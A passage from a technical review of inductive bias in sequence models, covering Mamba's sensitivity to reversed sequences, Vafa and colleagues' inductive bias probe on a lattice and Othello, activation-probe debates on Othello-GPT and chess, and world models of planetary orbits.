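No architecture is best on every language. In the first two rows, the transformers' failure on broken prompts is little evidence about extrapolation, because they hadn't learned parity. Even on familiar prompts, they obeyed the even-number rule in only 39% and 16% of cases. In the rows with equal numbers, all three architectures were perfect on familiar prompts, so the transformer's lead there does reflect a difference in inductive bias, although even the transformer usually failed when there were three letters. Results also varied between seeds. On the language of a's and b's, the standard deviation was 16 percentage points for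 transformers and 21 for LSTMs. Mészáros and colleagues report the highest accuracy reached for each rule, which raises the figures for every architecture.

They also propose a standard for how a rational model should respond to an impossible prompt, since the training data assign it no probability. The model should consider every program that explains the training data and weight each by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the program's length. Nobody can compute this exactly, but it predicts that models learn simple rules first. Their transformer first learned "a's before b's" and then learned to produce equal numbers of each. This is one example of the predicted order, and it doesn't explain why architectures differ.

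### Mamba and reversed sequences

A preference between rules can come from a minor-looking component. Yu and Erichson traced one of Mamba's biases to its selective layer. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, traced another to the step before it, a short convolution that mixes each token's vector with the three before it. For four tokens v₁ to v₄, and for the same tokens in reverse, the convolution gives

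f = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + c₃v₃ + c₄v₄ + β

g = c₁v₄ + c₂v₃ + c₃v₂ + c₄v₁ + β

where the c's and β are learned weights, and each c multiplies a vector entry by entry. Unless the c's are equal, f and g generally differ, so the state-space layer receives unrelated vectors for a sequence and its mirror image.

To test the effect, Chen and colleagues used a task in which a number comes before two instructions. The instructions 1, 2, 3 and 4 mean "add 5", "add 1", "subtract 2" and "subtract 8", so "50, 1, 2" gives 56. The pair 3, 4 is an exception and subtracts 6 instead of 10. The pair 4, 3 never occurs in training. A model that carries out the two instructions in turn will answer 40 for "50, 4, 3", while a model that treats reversed pairs as equivalent will apply the exception and answer 44. Both rules fit the training data because every other pair gives the same result in either order.

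Mamba carried out the instructions in turn at almost every depth when its initial weights were small, but followed neither rule when they were large. Transformers can learn either rule, depending on the size of their initial weights. Chen and colleagues then changed the networks to find the cause. Cutting the state-space layer's connections from the number and the instructions to later tokens left Mamba's answers almost unchanged, so the information travelled through the convolution. When they set all the convolution weights to 1, so that order no longer mattered in the convolution, Mamba switched to treating reversed pairs as equivalent. Adding a similar convolution to a transformer gave it Mamba's original preference. These interventions are better evidence of a cause than a comparison of two whole architectures, which differ in many ways.

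The same bias can also prevent a model from learning a task. In a second experiment, the input listed five orderings of three numbers, such as 28, 92, 37, and ended with one of them reversed. The model had to identify which of the five had been reversed. Mamba reached 100% on the training data but did no better than guessing on new sequences, while a transformer solved the task. Mamba also solved it after Chen and colleagues let the tokens bypass the convolution and added position vectors. They note that the position vectors contributed significantly, so the convolution may not have been the only obstacle.

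The networks were small, with at most 128 numbers representing each token, and the main comparisons averaged three runs. Many large models with Mamba layers also have attention layers, which could match reversed sequences by themselves, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether the bias persists in those models. Researchers can use a small synthetic task to trace a preference to one component, but they can't use it to measure how much that component matters in a large model, where other components can perform the same function and the training text may already favour one of the rules.

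## Measuring inductive bias by comparing predictions across many refits

Experiments with ambiguous training data need a list of candidate rules, and nobody could write such a list for a board game. General measures of simplicity don't need one, but Teney and colleagues argue that most of them are hard to apply and too coarse to distinguish architectures. Discrepancy-based measures instead compare predictions, either across inputs or across models that fit the same data. Extrapolation uncertainty is one such measure. The inductive bias probe of Vafa and colleagues is another, but it counts only models that training actually produces. It refits one pretrained model to many small datasets and checks which inputs receive matching predictions.

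### One hundred sets of random labels

The probe starts from a postulated true state. In the simplest case, an agent moves along a corridor with five positions, which Vafa and colleagues call a lattice, and the true state is the agent's position. The tokens are "left", "right" and "stay". The agent starts at position 1, and the sequences contain only legal moves, so "left" never occurs at position 1 and "right" never occurs at position 5. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3.

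A model first learns to predict the next move in such sequences. The probe then works as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each position to give it a label, 0 or 1.
2. Draw 100 sequences and label each one with the label of the position where it ends.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these 100 examples (that is, continue training it from its pretrained weights).
4. Record the copy's predictions on other sequences.
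5. Repeat with new coin tosses until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

The labels are deliberately random, set by coin tosses. If a model extrapolates by position, each copy will predict the same label for two sequences that end at the same position, regardless of the tosses. For sequences that end at different positions, the labels come from separate tosses, so the two predictions should match in about half of the copies.

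Vafa and colleagues turn these two expectations into formulas for R-IB (respecting state) and D-IB (distinguishing state):

R-IB = average of 1[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] over datasets D and pairs with φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − average of 1[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] over datasets D and pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

Here φ(x) is the true state after input x, and m_D(x) is the prediction for x by the copy fine-tuned on dataset D. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if they don't. In practice the pairs come from a random sample of 2,000 inputs.

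Suppose four copies of a model make predictions for three sequences, a ("right, right, left"), b ("right, stay") and c ("right, right"). Only a and b share a state. The copies predict 1, 0, 1, 0 for a, 1, 0, 0, 0 for b and 1, 0, 1, 1 for c. The predictions for a and b match in three of the four copies, so the raw R-IB is 0.75. The predictions for a and c match in three copies and those for b and c in two, an average match rate of 0.625. The raw D-IB is one minus this average, or 0.375. A perfect learner would have an R-IB of 1 and an expected D-IB of 0.5. This model doesn't extrapolate purely by position, because its third copy gives a and b different labels, which no labelling of positions can do.

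The published tables rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The natural way is to double the raw D-IB, and to double the raw R-IB and subtract 1. The example then scores 0.5 on R-IB and 0.75 on D-IB. All scores from here on are rescaled.

Neither R-IB nor D-IB means much alone, because a trivial model can score perfectly on either one. A model that always predicts 1 has an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0, while a model that tosses a coin for every input has an R-IB of 0 and a D-IB of 1.

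### The oracle comparison

Real-valued outputs rarely match exactly, and states can be similar without being identical. For such cases Vafa and colleagues define extrapolative predictability, which measures how well a model's prediction on one input foretells its prediction on another:

Î(x, x′) = − min over h in H of the average over D of ℓ( h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′) )

The loss ℓ measures how far apart two outputs are, and H is the set of functions allowed to convert one output into the other. Î(x, x′) is 0 if the output for x perfectly predicts the output for x′, and it becomes more negative as the prediction gets worse. In the corridor example, let ℓ be 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, and let h leave outputs unchanged. Then Î(a, b) is −0.25, Î(a, c) is −0.25 and Î(b, c) is −0.5. The raw R-IB is 1 plus the average Î for same-state pairs, and the raw D-IB is the negative of the average Î for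 different-state pairs.

Whether the measure detects a relationship between two predictions depends on H. If every copy gave c the opposite of its prediction for a, knowing one would be enough to work out the other, but the measure detects this only if H contains the function that swaps 0 and 1. In all the experiments, H contains only the identity function, so such a pair would be measured as completely different.

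Predictability also needs a standard, since two similar states may deserve similar predictions. The standard is an oracle, a learner that receives the true state and a set G of admissible functions of it. From each dataset the oracle picks

m*_D = the g in G with the lowest average ℓ( g(φ(x)), y ) over the examples (x, y) in D

Putting m*_D in place of m_D in the formula for Î gives the oracle's own predictability, I*(x, x′). The final measure sorts pairs of inputs by the oracle's value and averages the model's value within each band:

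IB(s₁, s₂) = average of Î(x, x′) over pairs with s₁ ≤ I*(x, x′) ≤ s₂

If the model extrapolates as the oracle does, their predictabilities agree in every band, and a plot of one against the other follows the diagonal. The plot for a transformer trained on planetary orbits was far from the diagonal. When outputs are binary, the set of states is finite and G contains every possible labelling of the states, the oracle's predictability takes only two values, one for pairs in the same state and one for pairs in different states. The comparison then reduces to R-IB and D-IB.

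### Results on the lattice and on Othello

The second test uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model receives only a list of the squares played, up to 60 per game. The true state is the whole board, which the model never receives.

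Vafa and colleagues pretrained five architectures on next-move prediction, using about 10 million tokens for the lattice and 20 million games for Othello. After pretraining, each model's top prediction was always a legal move on the lattice and was legal between 99.2% and 99.9% of the time on Othello. As a baseline, the researchers ran the same probe on untrained networks, which started from random weights and saw only the 100 labelled examples. The first number in each table cell is for the untrained network and the second is for the pretrained one.

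| Architecture | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elman network | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

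On the five-position lattice, pretraining raised R-IB in every architecture. The pretrained LSTM scored best on both measures and the pretrained transformer scored worst. If the rescaling works as described above, two sequences that end at the same position received the same prediction from the LSTM 89% of the time and from the transformer 74% of the time. A random set of 100 examples will almost always include all five positions, so its labels determine the correct prediction for any other sequence. When two sequences that end at the same position receive different predictions, at least one prediction is therefore wrong. All the architectures did better on shorter lattices, and the transformer consistently scored lowest.

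This result fits Ebrahimi and colleagues' argument that a recurrent network has to incorporate each token into its state as it arrives, while a transformer doesn't. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recurrence, because the networks also differed in depth. For the lattice, the Elman network and the LSTM had two layers, the transformer had 12 and the Mamba models had 24.

On Othello, the order changes. The pretrained transformer has the highest R-IB, but its lead over Mamba is only 0.02, about the size of the uncertainty in each score. The transformer scored just as high before pretraining on 20 million Othello games, so its high score comes from its architecture or initial weights. Pretraining raised R-IB in the other four architectures and lowered D-IB in all five.

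Every model had a worse D-IB on Othello than on the lattice, but every pretrained model except the LSTM had a higher R-IB on Othello. Vafa and colleagues' statement that every model does worse on Othello is therefore true of D-IB but not of R-IB.

The low D-IB is odd given how Vafa and colleagues built the Othello test. In randomly chosen games, two move lists that lead to the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order. A model could therefore seem to use the board while checking only which squares had been played. To prevent this, they took one common position after ten moves and used every legal reordering of the moves that lead to it, which gave 210 openings and, counting every stage of each opening, 2,100 inputs. But every move adds a disc, so inputs of different lengths can never lead to the same board, and about nine in ten random pairs differ in length. A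 model could separate all of those pairs just by counting moves, so the low D-IB can't be due to boards that are hard to tell apart.

### What D-IB penalises

A better explanation is that D-IB penalises some reasonable ways of extrapolating. A D-IB of 1 requires predictions for different boards to be unrelated, even if the boards differ by a single disc. A learner that identifies the board perfectly and gives similar boards similar predictions will therefore have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB below 1. The same happens if the learner predicts the most common label for boards that are not among its examples, which is sensible when the dataset is small. The general version of the probe could account for this by restricting G to functions that change gradually with the state, but the Othello test allows every labelling of boards.

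Most questions people would ask about an Othello board have similar answers for similar boards. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the same ten models (an untrained and a pretrained version of each of five architectures) on three such questions: whether black or white has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edge. Pretraining improved accuracy for every architecture on every question. On the first question, it raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% and Mamba-2's from 82% to 97%. So the pretraining that lowered D-IB also made the models much better at learning functions of the board.

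The paper nevertheless concludes that models with better scores on the probe transfer better to new tasks. As evidence, it gives the correlations across the ten models between accuracy and the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), printed without signs as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 for the three questions. Recalculating them from the published scores gives the same magnitudes, but all three are negative, so a higher ratio went with worse transfer.

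Much of this correlation comes from one model, the untrained Elman network. Its predictions on the probe are almost a coin toss, with a D-IB of 0.99, so its ratio has a denominator of 0.01 and comes to about 23. No other model's ratio exceeds 5. The network also did by far the worst on the edge question. Leaving it out weakens the correlation from −0.96 to −0.43 but doesn't reverse it.

The two measures are more informative separately. Across the ten models, R-IB correlates with accuracy on the three questions at 0.53, 0.59 and 0.77, while D-IB correlates at about −0.7 with all three. Both patterns could reflect pretraining, which raised accuracy everywhere, raised R-IB in four of the five architectures and lowered D-IB in all of them. Among the five pretrained models, the correlations with R-IB are between 0.36 and 0.49, which means little with five data points. The transfer results therefore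 don't establish that the probe can predict which of several pretrained models will adapt best.

R-IB gives more reliable evidence against a bias towards the board than the other measure, because neither a preference for gradual change nor a default label would make a learner predict differently for two inputs with the same board. The pretrained Othello models did so in 15% to 22% of comparisons.

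### Grouping states by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that when a model doesn't extrapolate by the true state, it uses the set of legal next moves, since that set is all its original task requires. In the corridor, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, so training on next-move prediction could lead a model to treat them alike. Two different Othello boards can also have the same legal moves.

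To test the idea, they split D-IB into two parts, both using only pairs of inputs in different states. The first part uses pairs with the same legal moves, and the second uses pairs with different legal moves.

| Pretrained model | Lattice, same moves | Lattice, different moves | Othello, same moves | Othello, different moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elman network | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
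| Transformer | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The first part is lower than the second for every model in both domains, and Vafa and colleagues report that all the gaps are statistically significant. So the models tend to treat states alike when the legal moves are the same.

The tendency is only partial, though. A model that extrapolated purely by legal moves would score 0 on the first part and 1 on the second. In a long random walk along the corridor, the agent spends 2/13 of its time at each end and 3/13 at each middle position, so about 40% of pairs at different positions have the same legal moves. The model's overall D-IB would therefore be about 0.6. The real models score far above 0 on the first part. Grouping by legal moves also doesn't explain most of the transformer's shortfall on the lattice. If the transformer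 separated the middle positions as well as it separates the others, its D-IB would rise only from 0.68 to 0.71. The same change would halve Mamba's shortfall.

On Othello the grouping explains even less. Each model's overall D-IB is almost identical to its score for pairs of boards with different legal moves, which is possible only if pairs with the same legal moves are very rare (fewer than one in a hundred, judging from the published figures). Nearly all of the missing D-IB therefore comes from pairs whose legal moves differ.

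In a further experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned an Othello model to output the entire board. Its boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on the mistaken board frequently matched those on the true one. They conclude that the model recovers "enough of" the board to determine the legal moves. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because a single disc of the wrong colour can easily leave the legal moves unchanged.

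### Boards that other researchers read from the activations

These results seem to contradict a well-known finding about Othello-GPT, a transformer that processes lists of moves in the game Othello. Each layer of the network produces a vector of numbers, called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a fact from these activations, without changing the network. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes the original set-up, which used 64 linear probes, one for each square of the board. Each probe used the activations from one layer to classify its square as "black", "white" or "empty", and the researchers tested it on games left out of its training data. Because a linear classifier can compute so little by itself, the probes' success suggests that the network had already computed the state of the board.

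High probe accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the board is obvious from the moves. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) found that a baseline that records which player placed each disc, but never changes a disc's colour, gets 80% of squares right. The linear black/white/empty probe got 74%, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks the colour changes.

The result is very different if the probe has to say whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe then gets 99% right, compared with 81% for the same kind of baseline. Garg expresses this as a share of the possible improvement:

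U = (probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (highest possible accuracy − baseline accuracy)

The highest possible accuracy here is 1, since the moves determine the board. U is 92% for the probe that uses "mine" and "theirs", and −30% for the one that uses black and white. Nanda's claim in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* is based on the "mine" and "theirs" encoding. The inductive bias probe doesn't require choosing between encodings, because it depends only on whether two states are equal.

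R-IB can be compared with a baseline in the same way, using the untrained network's score as the baseline and 1 as the maximum. On the lattice, pretraining closes 60% of the gap between the two for the LSTM, 49% for Mamba-2, 42% for Mamba, 35% for the Elman network and 29% for the transformer. On Othello, it closes none of the gap for the transformer, even though probes can accurately recover the board from the transformer's activations.

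### Whether the network uses the board

One possible explanation is that the board is present in the activations but the network does not use it. The evidence is mixed. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained eight-layer transformers on Othello and on variants with different rules. In one variant, only the two outermost trapped discs change colour, and in another, trapped discs leave the board. They could read the board with linear probes in every variant. They then edited the activations to alter the board. A linear probe contains a direction for each fact, such as "this square is mine", and they added five times the relevant direction to the activations at all eight layers. The network's predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal on the altered board.

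Chawla and colleagues also took transformers that had learned two games and edited the board representation in one game using directions from a probe trained on the other. This worked almost as well as using the probe trained on the game being edited. So these networks use something very close to the board representation that the probes read, in much the same format for games with different rules. Chawla and colleagues note that editing every layer at once may be a stronger intervention than necessary, and they leave the effect of editing single layers largely open.

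The results for chess are different. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on chess games and tested them against opponents that tried to provoke illegal moves. On ordinary test games, the models trained on ten million random games chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. But one opponent always played the legal move that maximized the probability the model gave to any single illegal reply. It forced an illegal move in at least 97% of its games against these models.

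Another opponent chose the moves that caused the largest errors in the board read by a linear probe. If the models relied on that board, this should have been an effective way to make them play illegal moves. Against the models trained on ten million random games, it was less effective than playing legal moves at random. Of the illegal moves it did cause in models trained on the large datasets, only 2% to 19% would have been legal on the probe's board. So the activations usually contained enough information to rule these moves out.

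Balogh and Jelasity also compared the changes to the final layer that would most improve the board reading with those that would most improve next-move prediction. The two were almost perpendicular in every model. Training a model to predict the board alongside the moves barely changed how often it broke the rules.

The two papers may differ more because of the layers they studied than because of the games. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, where the network has mostly finished choosing its move. A network could use the board in its middle layers and still have an unused copy of it in the last layer. Chawla and colleagues changed all the layers, including those where the network might still be using the board.

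### How both findings can hold

A network that uses the board to choose its moves may not use it when learning something new. An activation probe uses many labelled positions to test a fixed network for a fact the researcher chose. The inductive bias probe tests what the network learns from 100 examples whose labels don't describe the board. Vafa and colleagues also note that researchers may be able to decode several different accounts of the state from the activations, and an activation probe can't show which one the model uses.

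For example, suppose a network's activations include two numbers. The first is 0.1 or −0.1, depending on the true state, and the second is 1 or −1, depending on the last move. An activation probe trained on enough examples can read the state perfectly from the first number. Now train a linear output layer, starting from zero weights, on a few examples in which the two numbers happen to have the same sign, so that either one would explain the labels. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the number it multiplies, so after one step the second number contributes 100 times as much to the output as the first. The predictions will therefore follow the last move, and two inputs in the same state can get different predictions.

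The vectors in the Othello networks have 768 entries, so a linear output layer trained on 100 examples can usually fit any labels, and in infinitely many ways. The board may be fully recoverable from those 768 numbers even if the solution that training finds depends mostly on other features. Fine-tuning also changes the inner layers, which complicates the analysis, but many different solutions can still fit the same examples.

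The ambiguity shrinks when the examples are more varied or the question suits the board better. This would explain why the same pretrained transformer can reach 96% accuracy at predicting which colour has more discs, even though it scores no better than an untrained one on R-IB. R-IB is more relevant than activation probes for a developer who wants to know what a model will do with a new task and little data. Editing the activations is a more direct way for a researcher to learn how the network chooses its next move.

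### How much the scores depend on the set-up

The scores depend on both the pretrained model and how it is fine-tuned. Vafa and colleagues repeated the Othello test with between 10 and 500 examples. With 10, every architecture came closer to predicting the same label for every input. All five had a lower R-IB and a higher D-IB with 500 examples than with 10. The transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85, while the Elman network's R-IB fell from 0.82 to 0.48 and its D-IB rose from 0.38 to 0.93. A learner that extrapolated by the board would have an R-IB of 1 at any dataset size, so the fall in R-IB is further evidence that the models rely on finer details of the move list once they have enough examples to separate inputs.

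The ranking of architectures also changes with the number of examples. The transformer has the highest R-IB with 10, 50 or 100 examples, but with 500 both Mamba models score higher than it does, at 0.65 and 0.64. The number of training steps matters less, except when there are few. With 10 steps instead of the usual 100, the LSTM has the highest R-IB, at 0.81. Most scores are stable after 50 steps, but the Elman network's R-IB keeps falling, from 0.67 at 50 steps to 0.55 at 500. A claim that one architecture has a stronger bias towards the board than another is therefore incomplete without the number of examples and training steps.

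To use the probe, a researcher must also propose what the true state is. This is easy for a corridor or a board game, where the rules define the state, but nobody has a comparable list of states for ordinary text. A low score shows that the model doesn't extrapolate by the proposed state, but not what it uses instead. A high R-IB with a low D-IB suggests that the model lumps states together, while the reverse suggests that it splits them according to the route taken. To learn more, the researcher has to guess a new grouping, such as by legal moves, and test it. Vafa and colleagues regard this as a limitation and call for methods that would construct the model's implicit states automatically.

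The comparison of all five architectures covers only two domains, the lattice and Othello. The lattice has at most five states, and every Othello input comes from the first ten moves of a game and leads to or branches around a single position. The transformer has the lowest R-IB in one domain and the highest in the other, so the results don't support a general ranking of architectures.

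## Experiments on planetary orbits and other physical motion

Vafa and colleagues also applied their probe to planetary motion, where the true state is a few physical quantities linked by Newton's law of gravity. Newton's theory predicts a planet's next position and also gives the force on the planet. If a model has learned the theory from positions, it should need few examples to learn forces.

### A transformer trained on ten million solar systems

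The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass. They recorded all positions at regular intervals of either a week or half a year. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about 0.014 AU wide (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun) and used the bins as tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

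The model's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² above 0.9999). Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the previous position when predicting one step ahead, and roughly 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

The state of a planet and its star consists of six numbers: two each for relative position and relative velocity, and the two masses. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets whose labels were linear functions of these numbers, refitted the transformer to each, and compared its extrapolative predictability with that of an oracle given the true state. The two agreed poorly. The transformer made similar predictions for very different states, and its predictions also differed between states that were very similar.

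They then refitted the transformer to actual forces. They supplied the force at 1% of the recorded positions of the planets in our solar system, and the predicted forces at the other positions pointed in visibly wrong directions. An oracle that averages the forces of the two labelled examples with the most similar true states did well, so the labels were sufficient for a learner that extrapolates by state. But the oracle has an easier task because it is given the masses and velocities, which the transformer has to infer from positions.

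One of those numbers can't be inferred. A planet's mass cancels out of its equation of motion when the star is much heavier, so a light planet and a heavy one can follow the same orbit. This could explain part of the failure, but probably not most of it. Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses can be inferred from the motion, and labelled two points on every test orbit. The results were almost as bad as before.

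For a larger test, they refitted the transformer to the strength of the force in 9,000 two-body systems. They then used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit its predictions. The correct formula is m₁m₂/r², but the search returned a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance, and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search on the oracle's predictions found the correct law all five times.

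The result shows that the refitted network's function is far from Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample, which is more than the evidence supports. All five samples came from the predictions of one refitted network, which computes a single function. If no short formula fits that function well, the search can return a different poor fit for each set of points.

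### How the bins destroy nearness

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to three design choices and replace each one. The first is the use of bins. Each bin starts with its own random vector of weights, so before training, two adjacent bins are as unrelated as two at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from data which bins are close together.

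Liu and colleagues searched the token vectors of the network released by Vafa and colleagues for the direction that best matched each true coordinate. The R² was about 0.86 for both x and y. If all bins are weighted equally, this corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the sun. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds, one per quadrant. They argue that a network with such a poor map can't reliably compute force, which depends on distance.

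They acknowledge that the network might store a better map in nonlinear form. Something like this must be true, since it predicts positions so accurately. But a better linear map is possible. In experiments on sine waves with D training tokens and V bins, they found

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

so doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. With 7,000 bins, the gains slowed at large amounts of data, while cutting the number to 128 improved the map dramatically.

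The bins also blur the effect of gravity. In one week, gravity bends the Earth's path away from a straight line by about 0.014 AU, or one bin, but it bends Jupiter's by only about a twenty-seventh of a bin. A model can therefore infer almost nothing about the force on an outer planet from a few neighbouring weekly positions, and has to use a longer stretch of the orbit.

### Continuous coordinates need noisy training

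Vafa and colleagues tried feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the weaker results with ordinary numbers to errors that build up when the model's predictions become its next inputs. They trained small transformers on simulated orbits, gave them 50 positions and had them generate the next 50. The first errors were tiny, but the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Bins limit this buildup because each prediction snaps to one of a fixed set of positions.

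Their solution was to add random noise to the input positions during training while keeping the target exact:

loss = Σ |rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)|²

Here rᵢ is the position at step i, f is the network, each ε is random noise and σ is the noise strength. The network learns to predict from slightly wrong positions, as it must when it runs on its own output. The orbits had average radii between 0.5 and 2 units, and a moderate σ of 0.1 worked best. When σ and the number of bins were both tuned, continuous coordinates beat bins at every amount of data. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than bins when data were plentiful, which fits Vafa and colleagues' earlier finding.

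### Two positions or a hundred

Even with continuous coordinates and noise, the networks did not represent force precisely until Liu and colleagues shortened the context, the number of past positions that attention can reach. Newton's law determines acceleration, so a planet's current position and velocity fix the rest of its path. For short time steps Δt, this gives

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − Δt² GM rₜ / |rₜ|³

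where G is the gravitational constant and M the star's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. On a circular orbit of radius 1, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, the straight line misses the next position by 0.04, while the full formula misses it by about 0.0001. Two past positions are therefore enough.

A model can also predict the next position without computing a force. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, so the model can fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and continue along it.

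Liu and colleagues trained transformers with different context lengths and tested which quantities a linear probe could read from their activations. With a context of 2, the probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, but the parameters of the ellipse (its axes, orientation and elongation) with only about 0.9. With a context of 100, the R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse parameters and 0.9 for the force. The change between these lengths was gradual.

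The networks with long contexts also made more accurate long-range predictions than the short-context network, whose activations best matched Newton's law. The two-position formula roughly doubles any error in the latest position when predicting the next one, whereas fitting a curve through 100 points averages out their individual errors.

Attention span is therefore itself an inductive bias. The architecture of a transformer with a context of 100 allows it to compute the force from the last two positions and ignore the rest. On exact data, this rule predicts the same next position as the ellipse. Training nevertheless led to activations more consistent with the ellipse, and restricting the span made them more consistent with the force rule, although the laws that generated the data were the same.

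### How far the reply answers the original result

Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test that the original transformer failed, which was to refit the network to a few forces. So they did not show that a network would use forces to extrapolate just because a probe can read them from its activations. As with Othello, a probe can recover a quantity that the network doesn't use when it learns something new. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) had studied a simpler system, a mass on a spring. They required causal evidence as well as readable activations before concluding that their transformers computed the motion with a known numerical method, the matrix exponential.

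The R² values also need a baseline. On a circular orbit, the components of the force are exactly proportional to the planet's coordinates, so part of a probe's score can come from position alone. This makes an R² of 0.9 for the force less impressive. Position alone is much less likely to explain an R² of 0.999 across orbits of many shapes and sizes.

The simplified setup matters more. Each of Liu and colleagues' orbits had one planet, a sun fixed at the origin, one time step and GM = 1, so the force depends only on the planet's current position. In the original data, the star's mass varied tenfold between systems. A model can't infer that mass from two positions, because almost any two points could lie on the path of either a slow planet near a light star or a fast one near a heavy star. It needs a third position to measure how sharply the path bends. The context of 2 that worked so well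 in the reply would therefore be too short for the original problem.

Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, proved a general version of this point. Suppose each series in a collection depends on its last P values, plus noise, through a rule with unknown constants φ that differ between series. If the last P values leave some doubt about φ that affects the prediction, no model with a context of only P can reach the lowest possible error. For a context W of at least P, the best achievable mean squared error is

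average of Var( E[xₜ | last P values, φ] | last W values ) + noise variance

The first term is the disagreement between the rules that could still have produced the series, and extra context can reduce it. In a test with 1,000 series, each with its own rule and P = 2, recurrent networks each trained on a single series were near the optimum with a context of 2. A single network trained on all the series needed far more context.

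In the orbit data, a model can therefore use a long context to fit an ellipse or to work out the star's mass. Shortening the context makes the model less likely to fit an ellipse, but also prevents it from working out the mass.

If the unknown constant is part of the input, a model can extrapolate to new kinds of behavior from a very short context. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) shows this with the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x with r x(1 − x). A transformer with only 8,304 weights received r and the latest x. It trained on values of r between 2 and 3, where x always settles on a single value. As r increases beyond 3, the true map cycles through 2, then 4, then 8 and more values, and then becomes chaotic. The transformer reproduced these doublings up to a cycle of 128. The intervals of r between doublings shrank by a factor of 4.6687, compared with 4.6691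 for the true map at the same stage. When the researchers shuffled the values of r among the training examples, the cycles disappeared.

### Refitting to forces again

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran a refitting test in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They kept the 7,000 bins, a context of 999 positions and a transformer of about 109 million weights, but trained on only 100,000 orbits. They then refitted the transformer to 25 force labels on each of 16 orbits (eight planets at two time intervals) and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces. A cosine of 1 means the predicted force points in the same direction as the true force, and 0 means the two are perpendicular.

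The plain transformer averaged 0.337. A variant that predicted changes in position relative to the star averaged 0.544. This variant was also trained so that its activations for a planet, combined with the planet's next displacement, predicted its activations one step later. When Christou and colleagues doubled the star's mass without refitting, the plain transformer's average fell to 0.271 and the variant's fell to 0.413.

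So a bias towards force can be strengthened without shortening the context, but the improved model was still well short of Newton's law, with a cosine of 0.544, or an angle of 57 degrees. The comparison used only one pretraining seed and tested only the force's direction, which is easier than its magnitude because it doesn't depend on the masses.

The variant that predicted positions most accurately was again not the best at learning forces. It had a component for the distances and relative motion between bodies, and its position error was less than half that of the variant that did best on forces. This supports Vafa and colleagues' original point that accurate prediction of positions is poor evidence about what a model will learn next.

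### Motion with some variables missing

Earlier work compared architectures on systems where the model receives only part of the state. It relies on Takens' theorem that if several variables influence each other, enough past values of one usually determine the others. A list of these past values is called a delay embedding.

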